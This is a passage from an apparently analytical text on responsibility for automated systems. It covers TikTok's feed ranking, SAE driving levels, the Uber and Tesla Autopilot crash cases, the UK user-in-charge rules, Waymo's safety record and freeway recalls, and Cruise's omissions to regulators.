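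The November case is the closest to ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission criticises TikTok's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it. The Commission considers the "not interested" button ineffective and wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control.

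Ignoring viewing time would stop the software from treating a distressed teenager's attention as a request for more, but the software would also have less data on people who watch videos and never tap anything. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, and the Twitter simulation gives some reason to expect that this would make the feed less angry. That simulation measured political hostility, though, and a teenager preoccupied with her weight might explicitly ask for weight-loss videos.

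The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. For example, TikTok could set up 100 accounts that each watch 20 weight-loss videos, tap "not interested" on the next five and then scroll through 200 more. A matching set of accounts would do the same without tapping the button. If weight-loss videos made up 40 percent of the feed for accounts that didn't tap the button and 35 percent for those that did, TikTok would know that the button had little effect and could give it more weight before relying on teenagers to protect themselves.

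## Cars that a driver must supervise

A driver whose car is steering itself may have only two or three seconds to see a danger, understand it and brake. How much of this is the driver's job depends on how the carmaker has divided the driving between person and machine.

### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

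| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, on any road a person could drive | System | System |

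At Levels 3 and 4 the system drives only in the conditions its maker designed it for, such as a motorway in dry weather.

A Level 2 car can keep to its lane and hold its distance from the car in front, but it may drive past a stop sign without any warning. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), SAE recommends that the driver brake, accelerate and steer "just as if the system is not engaged". This advice is hard to follow because people switch the system on to avoid some of that work.

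At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. The maker therefore has to build a car that can detect when it is reaching its limits and give the driver enough notice, whereas a Level 2 driver may get no notice.

The levels describe what a maker intends a system to do, which may differ from what it can do safely. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* discusses whether the Uber test car in the first case below was Level 3 or Level 4. The person in the driver's seat had to watch the road in either case because the software was unfinished.

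### How long a takeover takes

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when prompted, with no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had been monitoring the car and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that average takeover times were shorter in urgent situations and longer when drivers were holding a phone or tablet.

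At 62 mph a car covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels about 140 metres during a five-second takeover. Hard braking on a dry road adds about 40 metres. The slowest person in the simulator would have travelled more than 700 metres before taking control. If a carmaker sets the warning time by the median driver, half of all drivers will not have enough time.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat of the car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and her job was to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*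 (2019), gives a timeline from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | No change |
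| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alert sounded as the software started a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it never identified her steady path across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

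Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, and it gave the driver no alert during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to prevent this one, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

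The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of how Herzberg crossed the road. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, when the British organisation Thatcham Research tested the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

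Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Vasquez looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began about six seconds before the crash and ended about one second before it. Fox News reports that Vasquez's lawyers said in court that the operator had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played.

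An attentive driver could probably have stopped. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of Herzberg. (The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that braking takes from the time to impact. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed, so the driver really had more than 2.5 seconds.)

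### Who could have prevented Herzberg's death

Vasquez could have foreseen and prevented the danger. Uber's training covered pedestrians who step into the road, and its operators encountered them routinely. Paying attention would have taken little effort. But the NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it seldom fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

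Uber could have foreseen both the pedestrian and the operator's inattention. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators for a hazard that its software was not designed to handle. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it seldom checked the recordings from the cameras facing them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of Vasquez before the crash. In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars.

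By December 2018 Uber had put the second person back in the car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and changed a radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could work alongside its own software. Uber made these changes within nine months of the death, which suggests that they would have been practical earlier, although precautions can look more obvious in hindsight.

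The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. According to Jones Day (2019), an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in March 2019 and did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Newsday (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

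Vasquez is only a partial example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because an operator watching the road would have had enough control to prevent the death. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no jury weighed the operator's choices against the company's.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury did make that comparison in a case about a Tesla crash. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

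McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He admitted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car gave no warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46 metres away and McGee was looking at the floor. Even a driver who braked instantly would barely have had enough distance to stop.

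Many of the facts in the court's order before trial help both sides.

| | Against the driver | Against Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and similar roads | Tesla let them switch it on elsewhere |
| Earlier inattention | Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for not paying attention | Tesla recorded this, but McGee could get Autopilot back by putting the car in park and then in drive |
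| Expectations | He knew that the car would not stop for signs or lights | He thought it would stop for a parked car |
| Publicity | He said Elon Musk's statements did not affect his decision to buy | A Tesla video had said "the car is driving itself", and he had probably watched videos about its features |

McGee could easily foresee that looking away at 62 mph might kill someone, and he could have prevented it by leaving the phone on the floor. Tesla could not know about the phone, but it could foresee this kind of accident because its records showed that he kept ignoring the road. The plaintiffs' side agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But weeks earlier, Tesla could have locked him out of Autopilot for longer or limited it to the roads named in the manual.

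The case against Tesla is weakest on whether either step would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it, and that limiting where it worked would not have stopped him from accelerating. They answered that Autopilot had made him complacent and confused about what the car could do. The evidence on automation bias and long periods of monitoring makes this plausible, but it does not prove that McGee would have watched the road without Autopilot.

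In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla. For that share, Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. These figures imply total losses of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

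Under manufacturer residual liability, Tesla would have owed nothing, because McGee was careless.

### The appeal

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

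The punitive award is the largest sum in dispute. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that Florida law either barred punitive damages in this case or capped them at three times the compensation Tesla itself owed. It also argued that the US Constitution capped them at an amount equal to that compensation. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-times cap.

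| If the appeal court... | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds everything | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| applies the three-times limit to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| limits punitive damages to the same amount as compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| removes punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
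| finds Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The three-times limit would reduce the $200 million award only if the court applies it to Tesla's share of the compensation, because three times the full $129 million is $387 million.

In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This confuses Tesla's share of the fault with how bad its own conduct was, which is what punitive damages depend on. A company that contributed only 10 percent to a death could still deserve punishment for what it did. Tesla's better argument is that it warned drivers every time they switched the automated steering on, so its conduct was not bad enough to deserve punishment. The plaintiffs can reply that Tesla knew from its own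 data that the warnings weren't working on McGee.

### When the driver overrides the car

The case is harder to judge because McGee was pressing the accelerator. He pressed it lightly enough that Autopilot kept steering, but doing so cancelled Autopilot's speed limit. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would no longer brake. He crashed 66 seconds later. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the emergency brakes.

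Suppose instead that a driver floors the accelerator, Autopilot shuts off completely, and the car leaves the road two seconds later. The driver was doing all the driving by then, so the name "Autopilot" and the earlier lockouts have much less to do with the crash. An investigator would check the pedal log to confirm what the driver did, then check whether the car accelerated as the driver intended. If it did, the case would be much like a crash in an ordinary car.

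A partial override is more dangerous in one respect, because the driver may not know which tasks the car is still doing. McGee could feel the car steering itself around bends, which may have led him to think it was still keeping him safe. Tesla could have prevented this confusion by making the system shut off fully, with a loud alert, whenever a driver held the car well above its limit. That would have irritated drivers who accelerate briefly to overtake, so the system might have needed a short grace period.

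### The user-in-charge in Britain

British law defines more clearly when the driver is responsible. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise features that can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. Autopilot as McGee used it would not qualify, so in Britain he would have had the same duties as any other driver.

A *user-in-charge* is a person who sits where they could take control of the car but is not controlling it while an authorised feature drives. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person commits no offence through the way the car drives, so prosecutors cannot treat them as a dangerous driver if it speeds or hits a cyclist. The protection was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and ministers have to bring it in by regulation.

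The handover starts with a *transition demand*, a signal that the user must take control within a set period. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves the length of this period to the requirements for each type of vehicle. These are meant to ensure that the user can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond, that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime, and that it responds safely if the user does nothing. The table assumes a ten-second period, in which a car at 62 mph travels about 280 metres.

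| When the offence would occur | Is the user criminally liable for the driving? |
|---|---|
| Before the demand | No |
| Four seconds after it, with the car still driving | No |
| Just after the user takes over at six seconds | Not for harm that results from what the car did earlier, if the user then drives as a careful and competent driver would |
| Twelve seconds after it, with no response from the user | Yes, unless the harm results from the car breaking the rules on coping safely with a user who does nothing |

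The third row protects someone who takes over with a collision already unavoidable. Vasquez's last-moment turn of the wheel shows why this matters. Without such a rule, a car could hand over control a fraction of a second before impact and leave a person legally in charge of a crash they could not prevent. (Vasquez would not have benefited, because Uber's software needed somebody to watch it.)

The user remains responsible throughout for where they leave the car parked, for unpaid tolls, and for their own fitness and qualifications to drive. They lose the protection if they tamper with the equipment so that the feature works where it shouldn't. They commit an offence if they switch the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with bald tyres. If this causes a death, they can go to prison for life. A user who climbs into the back seat loses the protection because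 they are no longer in a position to take control, and the law still treats them as the driver.

These rules cover only criminal liability. An injured person claims compensation first from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from others (Lewis Silkin, 2024). The injured person therefore doesn't have to wait while the user and the carmaker argue about who was driving.

A user facing prosecution has a harder task, because they must prove under the Act that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not run out. Suppose the car's log shows a demand twelve seconds before the crash, but the user remembers hearing an alarm only just before impact. The user would need evidence that the alarm did not sound when the demand was logged, and that evidence may exist only in records the carmaker controls.

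## Driverless cars and the companies that run them

A passenger in a driverless car has no duty to watch the road and usually no way to steer or brake. In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a robotaxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The car drove into a construction zone, and police chased it. Slade saw the signs and lights, felt the car speed up and thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The couple could foresee a crash as well as any driver could, but only people outside the car could prevent one, and most of them had made their decisions before the trip began.

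### The decisions that people still make

| Decision | What people have to settle | At Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when to run | Which roads, speeds and weather the cars can handle | The company proposes and regulators approve |
| Software release | Whether a new version is safe enough for the whole fleet | Staff check each version against internal guidelines |
| Remote assistance | What a car may ask, and how many people are there to answer | The company added remote help for construction zones in summer 2026 |
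| Maintenance | Whether brakes, tyres and sensors are fit for the road | The company owns the cars, so it can't blame a careless private owner |
| Recall | When a fault is serious enough to change or stop the cars | An internal safety board decides |

In California, two agencies decide where driverless cars may carry passengers. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asks the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve a passenger safety plan for a larger area. The Department of Motor Vehicles had already approved that area in November 2025.

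One mistake in a software release can affect thousands of cars, unlike any decision an individual driver makes. Because Waymo owns its fleet, it can carry out a recall by installing new software without asking any customer to bring in a car.

### What a remote assistant can and cannot do

When Waymo's software can't determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends a question and live camera views to a remote human assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, but the software normally keeps control of the car.

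Remote help works best when the car can wait. At 65 mph, a car would travel about 290 metres if an assistant took ten seconds to work out what the cameras showed. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) notes that remote help may not be enough when conditions change suddenly on a fast road.

An assistant also can't help with a problem unless the software detects it and sends a question. If the software mistakes a construction zone for an open lane, nothing triggers a question, even if the assistant could have understood the scene.

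The assistant can be wrong too. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin asked an assistant in January 2026 whether a school bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Finally, many cars may need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a question to a remote assistant every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about four assistants are busy. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and each car asks every five minutes, the company needs 100. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped in the streets during a blackout. Waymo said a surge in requests for confirmation had caused delays.

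### How Waymo calculates its safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. It builds the comparison like this:

1. Count the Waymo cars in crashes where anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The counts come from reports that the company must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.
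2. Take police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. Raise the human figure, because police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
5. Divide by miles driven.

The result is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of about 82 percent. Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent.

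| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| All injury crashes | About 1,020 | About 180 |

Dividing crashes by miles driven matters because Waymo's fleet is growing. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

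Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles. It found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The second figure depends on a judgment about which minor bumps a reasonable person would report. It also varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

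Slower driving may explain part of the advantage. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Jacobs also points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT's Bryan Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by earlier versions.

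These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but only a very large error would turn an 82 percent reduction into an increase. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong. It doesn't show whether they are safe on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

### Why a safer fleet can fail in new ways

Software can prevent many ordinary crashes and still make mistakes that an attentive person would rarely make. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but didn't stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the update, according to The Straits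 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Suppose a fleet prevents 800 injury crashes but causes ten of a kind that human drivers hardly ever cause. The city has 790 fewer injury crashes, which is an excellent result, but the people injured in those ten can still fairly ask why nobody fixed the fault that hurt them.

The new failures also tend to occur in groups because the cars share the same software. A crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, and Waymo's trouble on freeways began that way.

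### The freeway closures

Waymo started offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. The table follows what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
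| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows where its cars can run, to reduce their exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall for closed lanes without a finished fix |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the spring incidents its software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update was supposed to correct both faults and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and enabled remote assistants to help more.

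In November, the DMV cited two incidents. Three cars had entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Sataua dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, so it may be separate from the three incidents on 9 November. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will lift the ban only after Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

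Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 cars in the fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The November incidents were foreseeable. Waymo had told NHTSA in July that all 3,871 of its freeway-capable cars had the original defect, and a first software fix often leaves some cases unsolved. Even in April, closed lanes were a foreseeable hazard, since anyone planning to run cars on freeways would expect roadworks.

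Waymo could also have prevented the incidents by staying off freeways until it had better evidence, though trips would have been slower. Trying a software fix and bringing passengers back gradually was reasonable. Letting eight new incidents accumulate before narrowing the service is harder to justify, unless the company learned of them late. The DMV could have required in the summer the evidence it now demands. The construction workers could have done almost nothing to prevent the incidents.

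Waymo stresses that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, but 11 incidents are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each had a 24 percent chance of causing a collision, all 11 would still pass without one about 5 percent of the time. The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a return to freeways might need. If test cars passed 1,000 closures without entering one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a fleet that met 500 closures a week might enter one or two of them every week.

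Nobody was hurt, so the construction workers could not sue for injury, but the DMV could still act because a driverless company needs its permit. Permits therefore have a big advantage over liability when faults show up as near misses.

### What Cruise left out

Permits work only if the regulator learns what happened. The company holds most of the records, so the regulator has to trust it to share them. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, damaged that trust in 2023.

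On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled towards the kerb, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

As with the barge in *Carroll Towing*, it helps to treat the two harms separately. The human driver caused the first impact, and Cruise's design caused the dragging. Cruise's engineers could not have predicted this sequence of events, but they could foresee that a person might end up under a car after a collision. They could have made the car stay still until it had ruled that out. Cruise made this change in a software recall the next month. A remote assistant would have had only seconds to step in.

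Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video but that connection problems may have kept regulators from seeing the dragging clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging didn't mention it, and a written report to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Cruise no longer holds a state permit to deploy its cars or to test them driverless.

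The omission mattered because Cruise could have prevented what happened in the missing seconds. A regulator who saw only the first impact would have blamed the human driver and left the same software on the road.

Waymo's spring recall report, by contrast, lists the dates, the number of incidents and the faults. But outsiders still depend on what companies choose to share, because companies must report crashes but don't have to publish their driverless mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and outsiders couldn't have calculated its crash rate without it.

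### Who answers when nobody was driving

Someone injured by a Waymo car has a simpler task than most victims in earlier cases, because one company fills several roles that different companies often fill in trucking.

| Role | Waymo robotaxi | Driverless truck, in a typical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Waymo | A developer such as Aurora |
| Vehicle maker | A carmaker such as Jaguar | A truck maker |
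| Fleet owner | Waymo | A haulage company |
| Remote assistance | Waymo, with contractors | The developer or the haulier |
| Maintenance | Waymo's responsibility | The haulier, or whoever its contract names |

Suppose a driverless truck needs 20 more metres to stop than its software expects and hits a car. If the haulier let the brakes wear out, it may be negligent. If the brakes were faulty when new, the truck maker may owe damages for a defective product. The software firm may also be liable if its system had recorded several long stops and kept driving at the same speed. Each company will hold some of the records and have a reason to blame the other two. Their contracts should therefore specify who checks the brakes, who receives the warnings and who can take the truck off the road.

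Driverless trucks have nobody on board to perform some of a driver's duties. For example, American rules call for the driver of a broken-down truck to set out warning devices on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that federal regulators have now allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab instead, and that Aurora wants 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030.

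A remote assistant's employer will usually have to pay for the assistant's careless mistakes at work. The assistant could still become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the wider system's failure, because a wrong click is easy to find in a log. In the Austin case, the assistant gave the wrong answer, but someone had also designed a system that let one wrong answer send a car past a school bus.

Shavell proposes that when two driverless cars collide, both makers should pay the state. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for licensed operators to take charge of journeys with no user-in-charge.

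### Citing a car without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Under California's AB 1777 and new DMV rules, police can now cite the company for its car's traffic violations. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that these officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Such an order is most useful at a fire or flood, where one decision can move every car. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) adds that the DMV has also approved testing of heavy driverless trucks.

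An ordinary fine would mean little to a company that provides half a million rides a week. If it received 100 fines of $300 each week, they would come to 6 cents a ride. The citations are more useful as records, because 20 of them for the same illegal turn would be evidence of a software fault that no single officer could see. The DMV can then restrict the company's permit, which costs it far more than a fine.

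Congress has considered national rules. As introduced in the House of Representatives, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. It would let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that don't meet standards written for human drivers, up from 2,500 now. It would also limit the states' power to regulate how automated systems perform. National rules would spare companies from meeting 50 sets of requirements. But a state agency took Waymo's cars off California's freeways, so the bill's value depends partly on whether states could still do that, or whether NHTSA would act as quickly.

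### Whom the software should be compared with

Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in an area to measure the effect of replacing ordinary driving. This is the right comparison for deciding whether a city should want robotaxis, but it is a low standard for judging a particular crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unpleasant concept, and Reimer thinks fleets will need to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

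Negligence law normally compares a driver's conduct with that of a reasonably careful driver. The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have argued for holding a "computer driver" to the same standard, and for holding the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. An injured person could then ask whether a careful human would have avoided the crash, without having to find a fault in millions of lines of code. In its own testing, Waymo makes a similar comparison with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. The company says it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

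The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld has proposed using the overall record instead. A design would be reasonably safe if testing showed that the vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Waymo's city driving would pass easily. But this test would make it harder for someone hit in a construction zone to recover damages, since the software's good record at junctions would count in its favour.

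Judging a driverless car against a careful human driver sets too low a standard where software can do better. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van. A careful human driver would hit the child, and so would company A's car, but company B's car would stop in time. If A could have given its cars the same ability for $50 each, the fact that a human would also have hit the child is a poor excuse.

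Requiring every company to match the safest system can lead to more injuries by keeping out companies that are safer than human drivers. Suppose a new company has 1.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 100 million miles, it would have about 197 fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 113 more than Waymo. Banning it would be a mistake in a town that Waymo doesn't serve, because people would go on driving themselves. Where passengers would otherwise take a Waymo, allowing the new company to operate would mean more injuries.

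Regulators could therefore use the overall record to decide whether a service may run, and restrict it where it does worse than a careful driver. In individual cases, courts could hold a company to at least the standard of a careful driver, and to a higher standard when a rival's system shows that a better precaution was practical. Waymo could then keep its city service because of its 82 percent, but could not use that figure to defend driving between the cones.
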